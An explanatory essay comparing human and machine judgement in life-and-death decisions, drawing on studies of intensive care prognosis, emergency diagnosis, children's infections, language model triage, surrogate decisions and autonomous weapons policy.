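# Whether humans or machines should make life-and-death decisions

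## What is being compared

A life-and-death decision is a choice whose foreseeable result is that a particular person lives or dies, or runs a much higher risk of dying. Doctors, soldiers, drivers, judges and juries make such choices. Computer programs now help people make some of them and make a few without human approval.

Consider a doctor in an intensive care unit who must decide whether to continue life support. Her patient has spent nine days on a ventilator, and his family has asked whether it is time to stop. A program has taken in his age, diagnosis and blood results, and the screen by the bed shows an 85% chance that he will die whatever the staff do. The doctor has the same chart. She also examined him this morning, and she thinks his chances are better than that. (The patient is invented, and so are the figures in the worked examples below.)

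One question is who decides better, as measured over many such patients by whose judgement comes closer to what happens and whose loses fewer people who could have lived. Another is who should be allowed to decide. That depends on who can give the family reasons, who will answer for a mistake, and whether some choices about a person's life belong to people however well a machine would make them. A hospital might find that the program predicts better and still insist that a doctor decide. It might also hold that the decision is the doctor's and find that she would decide better by deferring to the score.

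Campaigners and their critics often fail to separate how well a decision-maker performs from whether its decisions are legitimate. Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on weapons that choose and fire on targets without human intervention, arguing that they would lack the human qualities that act as a check on the killing of civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm. A machine that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do would largely answer the first objection but not the second. The second concerns legitimacy, which is whether the people subject to a decision have reason to accept it. Whether they do accept it is a separate matter, since people sometimes accept bad decisions and reject sound ones.

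### The settings and the machines

The evidence comes from five settings that differ in important ways. In intensive care, the doctor usually has hours or days to decide, and the patient may die under either choice. In organ allocation, giving a liver to one patient means withholding it from another. In war, the person deciding may intend to kill, and the enemy is trying to deceive them. On the roads, there is often no time to decide, so engineers make the real choices months earlier, when they determine how the car will brake. A death sentence is the slowest of the five decisions, with years for review, so urgency cannot excuse an error.

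"Machine judgement" covers any decision that comes from a fixed rule, a fitted statistical model or a language model without a person weighing the case. People write a fixed rule in advance, as with the Apgar score, a short checklist for judging the health of a newborn. To fit a statistical model, a computer weights each factor so that the output matches the outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. In intensive care, those outcomes can reflect doctors' earlier decisions. If doctors withdrew life support early from a certain kind of patient and those patients died, the model will rate similar patients as likely to die. A language model, trained on very large amounts of text, takes a description of the case in ordinary words and produces a recommendation with reasons. It can respond to facts that nobody planned for, but its answer may change with the wording of the question or from one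 run to the next.

People chose what the rule counts, which past cases the model learned from and what number triggers action. So the comparison is largely between a person judging this case now and other people who judged cases of this kind earlier, without seeing this one.

Humans often judge by intuition, which comes quickly from patterns they recognise and which they cannot fully explain. A doctor's sense that her patient will survive may rest on something real that the chart omits, or on very little. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, said that people relying on gut feeling form a coherent story by leaving out whatever does not fit, and that the story's coherence makes them confident. He advised delaying intuition until the separate facts are in, and then using it.

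### Accuracy, bias and noise

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a judgement matches what turns out to be true. Consistency means giving the same judgement on the same case, and similar judgements on similar cases. A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same inputs, but whether it treats similar cases alike depends on whether its inputs include what makes them similar. For example, a rule that leaves out frailty will treat a frail patient and a robust one of the same age identically. Reliability is broader, and means that a judge or system performs to a known standard over time and across the conditions of its use. The US Department of Defense requires something similar of weapon systems, which must show their performance and reliability "under realistic conditions".

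Error has two components. Bias is error that leans the same way on average. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case. In Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* the picture is a shooting arcade, where a biased team puts its shots close together but away from the bullseye; a noisy team would scatter them all round it. The formula that joins the two is

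mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The reason is short. Each doctor's error is the group's average error plus her own distance from that average. Square the sum and average over all the doctors, and the cross term vanishes, because the distances above and below cancel out.

Suppose a hospital asks every doctor in a unit to estimate one patient's risk of death. On average they overstate it by 5 percentage points, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 12 points. For a doctor picked at random, the mean squared error is 25 + 144 = 169. A rule that always overstates the risk by 10 points has a mean squared error of 100, so it is more accurate than the doctor even though its bias is twice the doctors' average. If the rule always overstated the risk by 15 points, its error would be 225, and it would be less accurate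 than the doctor. The two are equally accurate when the rule's bias is 13 points, so we need to know a perfectly consistent rule's bias to tell whether it is more accurate than the doctor.

The formula describes repeated judgements of a single case. Across many patients, a rule can have an average error of zero and still be badly wrong about nearly everyone, because it overstates the risk for some and understates it for others. Squaring the errors also treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, which is seldom right when one of them leads to a death.

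Noise is easier to measure than bias. As Kahneman pointed out to Nesterak, an organisation can give the same case to several people and look at the spread of their answers without knowing which is right. Measuring bias requires knowing the right answer, which may never be possible for the ventilated patient. If the doctor withdraws support and he dies, nobody learns whether he would have recovered. Hospitals and courts may therefore correct noise and neglect bias. They may also forget that only unwanted variation counts as noise. If one doctor disagrees with her colleagues because she noticed something they missed, a rule that removed her disagreement would make the decision worse. How widely doctors differ in practice, and why, are empirical questions.

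### Two errors and a threshold

An estimate becomes a decision only when somebody acts on it, and every such decision can go wrong in two directions.

| Setting | The act | Wrongful action | Wrongful inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Withdrawing life support | A patient who would have recovered dies | A dying patient endures treatment that cannot help him |
| Organ allocation | Giving the organ to this candidate | The organ goes to someone it cannot save | A patient it would have saved dies waiting |
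| War | Firing | A civilian dies | A real attacker gets through |
| Roads | Braking hard | The car stops for nothing and another hits it | The car strikes a pedestrian |
| Death sentences | Executing the prisoner | An innocent person dies | A guilty person escapes the penalty |

A judge who acts more readily makes more errors of wrongful action and fewer of wrongful inaction. Only better information reduces both kinds of error. The right balance between them depends on how bad each error is, and there is a standard way to work it out.

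Let p be the probability that action is warranted: that the figure on the road is an attacker, say. If the soldier fires, he is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful killing. If he holds fire, the expected cost is p times the cost of missing an attacker. Firing has the lower expected cost only when

p > cost of wrongful action ÷ (cost of wrongful action + cost of wrongful inaction)

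If a wrongful killing counts nine times as heavily as a missed attacker, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two errors count equally, it is 0.5, and at ninety-nine to one it is 0.99.

Medicine and law both use this reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived thresholds for when a physician should test, treat or do neither. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the treatment threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit/harm), which is the formula above in another form. Here, harm is what someone without the disease loses by being treated, and benefit is what a sick patient loses if the doctor fails to treat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes the same calculation for criminal convictions, where the threshold is also 0.9 if a false conviction is nine times as bad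 as a false acquittal.

In the bedside example, the screen shows an 85% chance that the case is hopeless. If the doctor thinks stopping too soon is nine times as bad as prolonging a hopeless case, the threshold for stopping is 90%, and she should continue treatment even if she trusts the score completely. If she thinks it is only four times as bad, the threshold falls to 80% and she should stop. The choice between these ratios is a value judgement, which the program's accuracy cannot settle. A program that gives a recommendation instead of a probability has that judgement built in, whether or not anyone at the hospital knows what it is.

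The treatment threshold also depends on whose values are used. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If he weighs the harms of treatment twice as heavily, his threshold doubles, so two patients with identical charts can rightly get different care. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) uses medicine to criticize the legal habit of starting from a slogan about how many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent. Kaplow argues that nobody would set a treatment threshold that way; they would ask how much the treatment helps people who need it and how much it harms people who don't.

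The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the ratio of false acquittals to false convictions depends on which cases come before the court, so a threshold of 0.9 does not necessarily produce nine false acquittals for every false conviction. Suppose the probabilities are accurate. If a hundred defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty, the court convicts them all, and about five are innocent. If each is 80% likely to be guilty, it acquits them all, and about eighty are guilty.

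A more serious objection is that even a sound, high probability may not be enough. In a puzzle from the same encyclopedia, ninety-nine of a hundred prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other takes no part, and nobody can tell which one is innocent. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty. Yet many people feel that a court could not convict him on that figure, because it applies equally to the innocent man. Some legal theorists reply that all evidence works by placing a person in a class with others, and that this feeling is a prejudice against statistics. The puzzle matters for machine judgement because a fitted model's output is also based on what happened to other people with the same recorded features. Doctors already use group data to treat individuals, and few patients object. People seem to want something more before the state punishes someone, and it is not obvious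 whether killing someone in war is more like medical treatment or criminal punishment in this respect.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most real arrangements mix people and machines, and the usual terms for these mixtures come from control engineering and the military. When a human is in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it. The doctor with the risk score is in the loop, but she is out of it when an implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock on its own.

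Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" can depend on which decision is meant. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), in which a US Army lawyer argues for dropping these labels, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, since she steers and can switch the system off, but only on the loop for choosing the speed and following distance. Official terms can also be unclear about the human's role. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, noted in 2013 that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons with a human supervisor as well as those without one.

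*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), though hostile to the whole loop metaphor, offers a more useful test: whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction. If the person is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a machine with a human in the loop does nothing, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. Neither default is safer everywhere. An emergency brake should work when the driver does nothing, because failing to brake is usually the worse error, while the nine-to-one weighting above implies that a weapon should not fire unless instructed. The test leaves out how much the person can see and understand, and whether she has time to change the outcome. Advocates of "meaningful human control" want to secure these conditions.

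Governments have not settled how much human involvement to require. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and according to War on the Rocks it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The same article objects that talk of a loop implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. It argues that human judgement belongs at the point where someone authorises force, before the weapon is deployed. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the US policy within 90 days and a review every year after, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be binding.

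## Direct comparisons of human and machine accuracy

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected early comparisons of people's predictions with those of formulas in a 1954 book, and researchers still set up the comparison much as he did. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes a clinical method, in which someone thinks over the data about a person, perhaps with colleagues, from a mechanical one, in which an equation or other fixed procedure combines the data. A human may have gathered the data in either case.

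### Meehl and the formulas

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, depending on how strict he was about relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training or schooling, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

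A study of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota shows the usual design. A clerk predicted each student's grades by putting their school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers plus an interview, a personality inventory, further test scores and an eight-page form. The counsellors' predictions correlated with grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's. The differences were not statistically significant, but the extra information had not made the counsellors more accurate than the clerk.

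In a study of 1,000 paroles from Illinois prisons, two prison psychiatrists were more accurate than a simple count of factors for and against when they predicted that a parole would succeed, but less accurate when they predicted failure. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. Their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also label a case doubtful, which let them avoid predicting some hard cases.

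Meehl was careful about what this proved. He did not know how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested their formulas on the same cases they had used to fit them, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Few had checked whether particular clinicians could consistently beat the equation. Later work answered some of these doubts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two methods did about equally well.

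A formula's advantage comes mainly from removing noise, since it gives each fact the same weight every time. Someone who has just seen one patient die unexpectedly may give the same symptom more weight in the next patient. A formula can work even without good weights, as the parole formula did by counting 21 factors equally. In another of Meehl's studies, skilled readers of case files rated specific features of a first interview, and a crude index made from their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new set of 47 cases. The same readers' overall predictions from those interviews were no better than chance and did not agree with one another. Kuncel (2013) likewise concludes from later reviews that people collect information effectively but are less good at combining it.

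A person can predict better than a formula when the person knows a decisive fact that the formula omits. Meehl's example was an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the equation. No formula can include every such fact, because each is rare and there are too many kinds.

People see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a clinician reverses a formula's prediction in 100 cases out of 1,000. In 20 of them she has spotted a real broken leg, and her reversal corrects an error. In the other 80 the fact she noticed doesn't matter, and the formula was right in 64 and wrong in 16. She has corrected 36 errors and made 64 new ones. With the same 20 real discoveries, she comes out ahead only if she makes fewer than about 33 reversals based on facts that don't matter. In one of Meehl's studies, college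 counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the formula, although the difference was of borderline significance.

### Predicting death in intensive care

Doctors have predicted deaths well in intensive care, though none of the above settles whether they or machines are better at it. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 studies that compared doctors' predictions for critically ill adults with those of scoring systems, which calculate a risk of death from measurements such as blood pressure and age. It assessed how well each separated the patients who died from those who survived. The usual measure is the area under a curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5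 and perfect prediction would score 1.

In the seven studies that allowed the calculation, doctors scored 0.85 and the scoring systems 0.63. Across all 12 studies, the doctors' advantage was smaller but still clear. Their diagnostic odds ratio was 1.92 times the scoring systems' (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08). The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a "will die" prediction among patients who die, divided by the odds of that prediction among survivors.

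The doctors probably knew unusual facts about some patients that made the score's prediction wrong. They could examine the patient and learn how he had lived before he fell ill, while the score used only its listed inputs. But Meehl's counsellors also had extra information and it did not help them, so this cannot fully explain why the doctors did better. The doctors' predictions may also have helped to bring about the deaths. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Critical Care*, cite reports that doctors' predictions of death strongly predict whether staff will later withdraw mechanical ventilation.

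Suppose a doctor judges 20 patients to be hopeless. Twelve would die under any treatment, and eight would recover with another week on the ventilator. If she withdraws support from all 20, they all die, and she appears to have been right about every patient when she was right about only 12. A score that rated the other eight as likely to live would appear wrong about all eight. The comparison therefore favours whoever controls the treatment. Nobody can say by how much, and hospitals differ in how readily they withdraw support.

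Even at face value, the result is limited to predictions made in the first 24 hours after admission, in studies published up to 2005. Sinuff and colleagues judged both doctors and scores too inaccurate at that stage to be of much use in clinical decisions. The area under the curve also measures only how well patients are ranked by risk. A score can rank patients perfectly while overstating everyone's risk, and a doctor who compares the risk with a threshold needs an accurate estimate.

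Detsky, Harhay and colleagues (2017) asked doctors and nurses in five intensive care units to predict outcomes for 303 patients. The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* reports that both groups predicted survival more accurately than how patients would function six months later, and that they were least accurate about cognition. Both were more accurate when they felt confident. Adding their predictions to a statistical model based on clinical measurements improved the model's ability to identify the patients who would die, so the staff evidently knew something that the measurements didn't capture. The less accurate predictions about function matter because families often ask what kind of life the patient would have if he survived.

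### Missed heart attacks

Doctors look worse in the emergency department. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer trained a model on hospital records to estimate each patient's risk of a heart attack. They then compared its estimates with doctors' decisions about whom to test.

A doctor who sends a high-risk patient home untested may have seen something reassuring that the records left out, and without a test result it is hard to tell whether the doctor or the model was right. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients afterwards. If the doctors' private knowledge had justified their decisions, those patients should have done well. Instead, many of the patients whom the model rated as high-risk went on to have heart attacks and other serious events, and some died. Doctors were also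 testing many patients whom the model rated as low-risk and who gained nothing from the test.

A comparison of emergency shifts provided a second check. Doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely chance, so the comparison shows what extra testing achieves. It supported the same conclusion, that doctors were testing the wrong patients and that simply testing more or fewer would leave much of that error in place.

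The researchers suggest that doctors assess risk too simply and give too much weight to signs that seem typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain. A model can use many weak signs at once, which also gave Meehl's formulas an advantage. But the finding concerns groups of patients, and a doctor may still be right to overrule the model for a particular patient.

### Gut feelings about sick children

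The best-known evidence for medical intuition comes from family doctors in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) studied 3,890 children with acute illnesses. At the end of each consultation, before any further tests, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious on clinical grounds and, separately, whether they felt that something was wrong even if they could not say why.

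The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill. Six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling present or unsure | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| Gut feeling absent | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a warning sign appears in people who have the illness than in people who don't. Here the sign appeared in 2 of the 6 infected children (33%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%). The ratio is therefore about 25, which would be impressive for any medical test.

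Yet only 2 of the 46 alarms were right, or about 4%. Before counting the gut feeling, the odds of a serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. The gut feeling multiplies those odds by 25, to about 1 to 22, so the child still very probably has no serious infection. By the threshold formula, acting on such a feeling makes sense if missing an infection is more than 22 times as bad as a false alarm. That is easier to believe when acting means getting a second opinion than when it means a risky treatment. The researchers recommended a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague and clear instructions to the parents.

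The ratio is imprecise because it is based on only six infected children. It would have been about 13 if only one of them had prompted a gut feeling, and about 38 if three had. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, which may have affected which infections the hospitals found.

Later studies found gut feeling less predictive. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians reported a gut feeling for 20% of them, so they were probably using the term more loosely than the Belgian doctors. Of these children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for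 other factors, especially wheezing and the drawing-in of the chest with each breath (odds ratio 1.11, interval 0.65 to 1.89). Clinicians nevertheless prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a gut feeling, compared with 26% of the others.

Turnbull and colleagues also tested a measure closer to the Belgian definition, a gut feeling about a child whose illness seemed mild, and again found no clear link with admission. The interval ran from 0.38 to 4.13, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It too had few serious outcomes, with only 78 admissions.

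*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) reports on 162 feverish patients in a children's emergency department in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of those 46 and about 19 of the other 116, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. The researchers call its predictive value "not significant", but their interval of 1.9 to 5.1 excludes 1, the value for a useless sign, so "weak" is a better description. Because serious infection was so common in this group, a gut feeling was right 55% of the time, far more often than in Belgium, where the likelihood ratio was eight times as high. How often doctors' hunches prove right therefore depends more on how common serious infection is among their patients than on how good their intuition is.

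In 21 of the 23 cases where the Riga doctors' gut feeling was correct, the child also showed a recognised danger sign such as drowsiness or fast breathing, so a checklist might have caught most of these children. In Belgium, though, the strongest ordinary trigger for a gut feeling was a parent's worry that this illness was unlike any before, which a checklist could include but a blood test could not detect. In an editorial in the *British Journal of General Practice*, Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that flags a child if the doctor has a gut feeling, or if there is breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, or diarrhoea in a child aged between one and two and a half. The rule catches 97% of serious infections and wrongly flags 13% of the other children. The doctor supplies the observations and the rule combines them, as Kuncel's summary would suggest.

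### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein had long held opposing views of expert intuition. Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements saved lives, while Kahneman studied experts whose confident forecasts were poor. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains cues regularly connected with what happens next and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback on their judgements. They also agreed that feeling confident does not prove that either condition holds.

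These conditions explain much of the evidence so far. An intensive care doctor sees many deaths and usually learns within days whether a patient survived, at least when treatment continues. An emergency doctor who sends a man home with an undetected heart attack may never find out. In the Belgian study, only 21 of the 3,890 children were admitted to hospital with a serious infection, so a family doctor gets few chances to learn how such an infection looks early on. Doctors in that study with more years in practice did not have more accurate gut feelings. Turnbull and colleagues found the same in England, and they also argue that experience without good feedback produces poor intuition.

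Outside medicine, the conditions for learning from experience often look worse. A driver gets constant feedback on steering but almost none on fatal collisions. A soldier who fires at a distant figure may never learn who it was, and when an enemy changes tactics, the same cues no longer predict the same outcomes. Most jurors decide one case and never find out whether they were right. A machine fitted to past cases also needs regular cues and correct outcomes to learn from, but it can learn from far more cases than any person will see.

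### Language models and emergency doctors

Language models allow a different kind of comparison because they can read a doctor's notes instead of a fixed list of measurements. Results depend heavily on which model researchers tested, which cases they used, and whom they compared it with.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, tested OpenAI's o1 series, models from 2024 that work through a problem before answering. They used the records of nearly 80 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The model and two senior doctors each read the text of the record as it stood at several points in the patient's stay and listed possible diagnoses. Other doctors scored the lists without knowing which were the model's. At triage, when staff knew least, the model's list included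 the right diagnosis or something very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for the doctors' lists.

This is better evidence than exam questions, since nobody had tidied up the records for the test. But the two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they worked from text alone. A doctor on duty would have seen the patient's colour and heard him breathe. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort ruling out what could kill the patient in the next few hours, and a count of correct diagnoses gives that no extra weight.

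Other tests have put doctors at a greater disadvantage. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and let each participant ask questions and order tests step by step. Microsoft's system, which coordinates several calls to a language model, correctly diagnosed at least 80% of the cases. Practising doctors correctly diagnosed about 20% of the cases they attempted, but they could not consult colleagues, reference books or search engines. The journal picks such cases because they are unusual, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate either would be with a typical mix of patients.

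The machine did worse in a test focused on emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offers the public for health questions. Doctors wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's sex or adding a relative who played down the symptoms, to get 960 answers. They compared each answer with the urgency level that a panel of doctors had agreed on using clinical guidelines.

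In about half of the true emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the panel. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but did worse when the danger was still developing. It advised some patients with failing breathing or diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood) to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, the relative's reassurance made a less urgent recommendation more likely. No working emergency doctors took the same test, so the study does not show how often they would also have recommended less urgent care than the panel.

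A language model can also be much less accurate when a layperson consults it than when it reads complete case notes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 people in Britain and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When three language models read the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and chose the right level of care about 56% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases, and did no better than people who used their usual sources. They often gave the model too little information or failed to pick out the useful part of its reply.

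### Predicting what a patient would want

Besides predicting illness or death, doctors need to know whether a patient who cannot speak would want to go on with treatment. In many legal systems, a relative is supposed to answer as the patient would, a standard that lawyers call substituted judgement. To measure how accurately relatives do this, researchers describe a situation, such as permanent coma after a stroke, to people who can still speak for themselves and ask whether they would want a given treatment. They then ask each person's relative to guess the answer.

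*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other representatives. The representatives guessed correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. Representatives may guess wrongly partly because they consult their own preferences. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) found that relatives' guesses leaned towards what they would want for themselves.

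A score of 68% is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the most common answer, called the modal preference, can score as well. If 70% of patients would refuse a particular treatment, always guessing "refuse" would be right 70% of the time, without any knowledge of the individual. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) tested this kind of rule on elderly patients and stated the result in their title: *Modal preferences predict elderly patients’ life-sustaining treatment choices as well as patients’ chosen surrogates do*.

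In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed building a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model that would use large surveys to estimate a patient's wishes from facts such as age, sex and religion. Such a model should do at least as well as always guessing the majority's answer, if the people surveyed resemble the patients. How much better it could do depends on how well those facts predict people's wishes about dying. A survey may leave out the patient's own reasons, just as the formula in Meehl's example leaves out the broken leg. The patient may have watched his father die on a ventilator, or want to live until a grandchild is born.

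*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes closing that gap with a language model trained on the person's own emails, messages and past medical choices. The paper argues that this is technically feasible but does not report a test on patients. Testing it would be difficult, because nearly all the evidence on preferences, including the 68% figure, comes from people imagining an illness they don't have. Some change their minds when they fall ill, and an incapacitated patient cannot confirm whether the prediction was right.

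## How consistent humans and machines are

An accuracy score averages over many cases, so a judge can score well and still treat individual patients arbitrarily. Researchers test for this by giving the same judge the same case twice, giving the same case to different judges, or giving a judge two cases that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the order in which the patients appear. A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. A doctor who stops treatment for every patient over 80 will make the same decision each time she sees the same case, but she will disagree with most of her colleagues, and she will treat a fit patient of 81 quite differently from a fit patient of 79.

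### Withdrawing life support

Researchers compare how hospitals treat similar patients, since no two hospitals treat the same patient at the same time. They have often studied severe brain injury, where doctors struggle to predict recovery and many deaths follow a decision to withdraw a ventilator or other life support.

In *Factors associated with withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy in severe traumatic brain injury*, Côte, Turgeon and colleagues (2011) randomly selected the charts of 720 ventilated patients, 120 from each of six Canadian centres. Of these patients, 228 died in hospital, 160 of them (70%) after the withdrawal of life support. Withdrawal preceded 18 of 40 deaths (45%) at one centre and 46 of 53 (87%) at another.

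The share of deaths that follow withdrawal of treatment can mislead, because it also depends on how many patients die despite full treatment. Of all 120 patients, 15% died after withdrawal at one of these centres and 38% at the other. Because the centres had different patients, the Canadian researchers adjusted for age, sex, pupil reaction and the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores how well a patient responds. The adjusted odds of withdrawal were still nearly six times as high at the centre where it was most likely as at the centre where it was least likely. About half of the deaths after withdrawal came within the first three days of care, when the prognosis is often still unclear.

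The evidence from continental Europe, which comes from a large brain injury research project called CENTER-TBI, is more mixed. *End-of-life practices in traumatic brain injury patients* (2020) reports a survey of staff at 67 of the project's hospitals about deaths in intensive care among patients with severe neurological damage. At 60% of the centres, staff estimated that half or fewer of these deaths followed the withdrawal of life support, which is well below the Canadian average. Van Veen, van der Jagt and colleagues (2021), in *Occurrence and timing of withdrawal of life-sustaining measures in traumatic brain injury*, found that neither the region nor the centre influenced when staff withdrew support. Hospitals could still disagree about which patients to stop treating, even if their timing is similar. The same researchers advised against early withdrawal whenever the prognosis is in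 doubt.

Medical practice also changes over time. In *Hospital mortality, withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy decisions and early secondary brain insults*, Chapalain, Huet and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 45,684 patients with brain injuries in 235 intensive care units in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Staff decided to withdraw life support from 7.5% of these patients in 2009 and 19.7% in 2024. The patients' average age rose by about eight years over that period, but the increase in decisions to withdraw life support remained after the researchers adjusted for age, the severity of the injury and how independently the patients had lived. They found no similar trend among patients with sepsis, strokes or other injuries.

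So British doctors in 2024 were more willing to stop treatment than earlier doctors were with similar patients. Perhaps the earlier doctors continued too long, or the later ones stopped too soon. The wishes of patients and families may also have changed. The records don't show which of these happened, but 52% of the decisions were made in the first three days, so it is reasonable to worry that doctors decided too quickly.

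American data come closer to the test in which patients differ only in something irrelevant. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral* (Hennessey, Martin and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,121 patients who had severe brain injuries in 2022. Hospitals withdrew or withheld life support from 32.0% of White patients, 16.3% of Hispanic patients and 14.3% of Black patients. Age explains part of the gap, since the median age was 51 for White patients and 33 for Black patients. After the researchers adjusted for age and several measures of severity, the odds for Black patients were still about half those for White patients (odds ratio 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.65).

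These figures don't show which group fared worse. Withdrawal typically came on the second day in hospital, although the American College of Surgeons recommends at least 72 hours of full treatment, so some White patients may have lost a chance of recovery that Black patients kept. Race has no bearing on whether a brain will heal, but it can be associated with differences in religion or in beliefs about the health system, which may properly affect what a family asks for. The gap is not an error if it reflects families' considered wishes, but it is a bias if it arises because doctors describe the same prognosis differently to different families.

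Records of this kind therefore mix noise with differences between patients and between families. Statistical adjustment removes only the recorded differences. Hennessey and colleagues note that the most common reasons for withdrawal among the Canadian patients were a low chance of survival (54%) and a prognosis that conflicted with the patient's wishes (34%). About a third of those decisions therefore ought to vary between patients even when the injuries are identical.

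Hospitals also count different things. The American figures include support that staff never started, while the British ones cover only the withdrawal of everything except comfort care. Ankerstjerne, Fenger and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care*, followed 694 patients in a Copenhagen unit. Within 30 days, 98% of patients died when staff withdrew treatment, compared with 32% when staff only ruled out further measures, such as resuscitation. A hospital that records both decisions under one heading will look readier to let patients die than one that separates them, even if their doctors make the same decisions.

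All these problems could make hospitals look less consistent than they are, but averages can also hide disagreement. If two doctors on a ward each withdraw support from a quarter of their patients, their rates will match even if they would choose different patients. Only giving the same case to several doctors, as Kahneman recommended, would reveal the difference.

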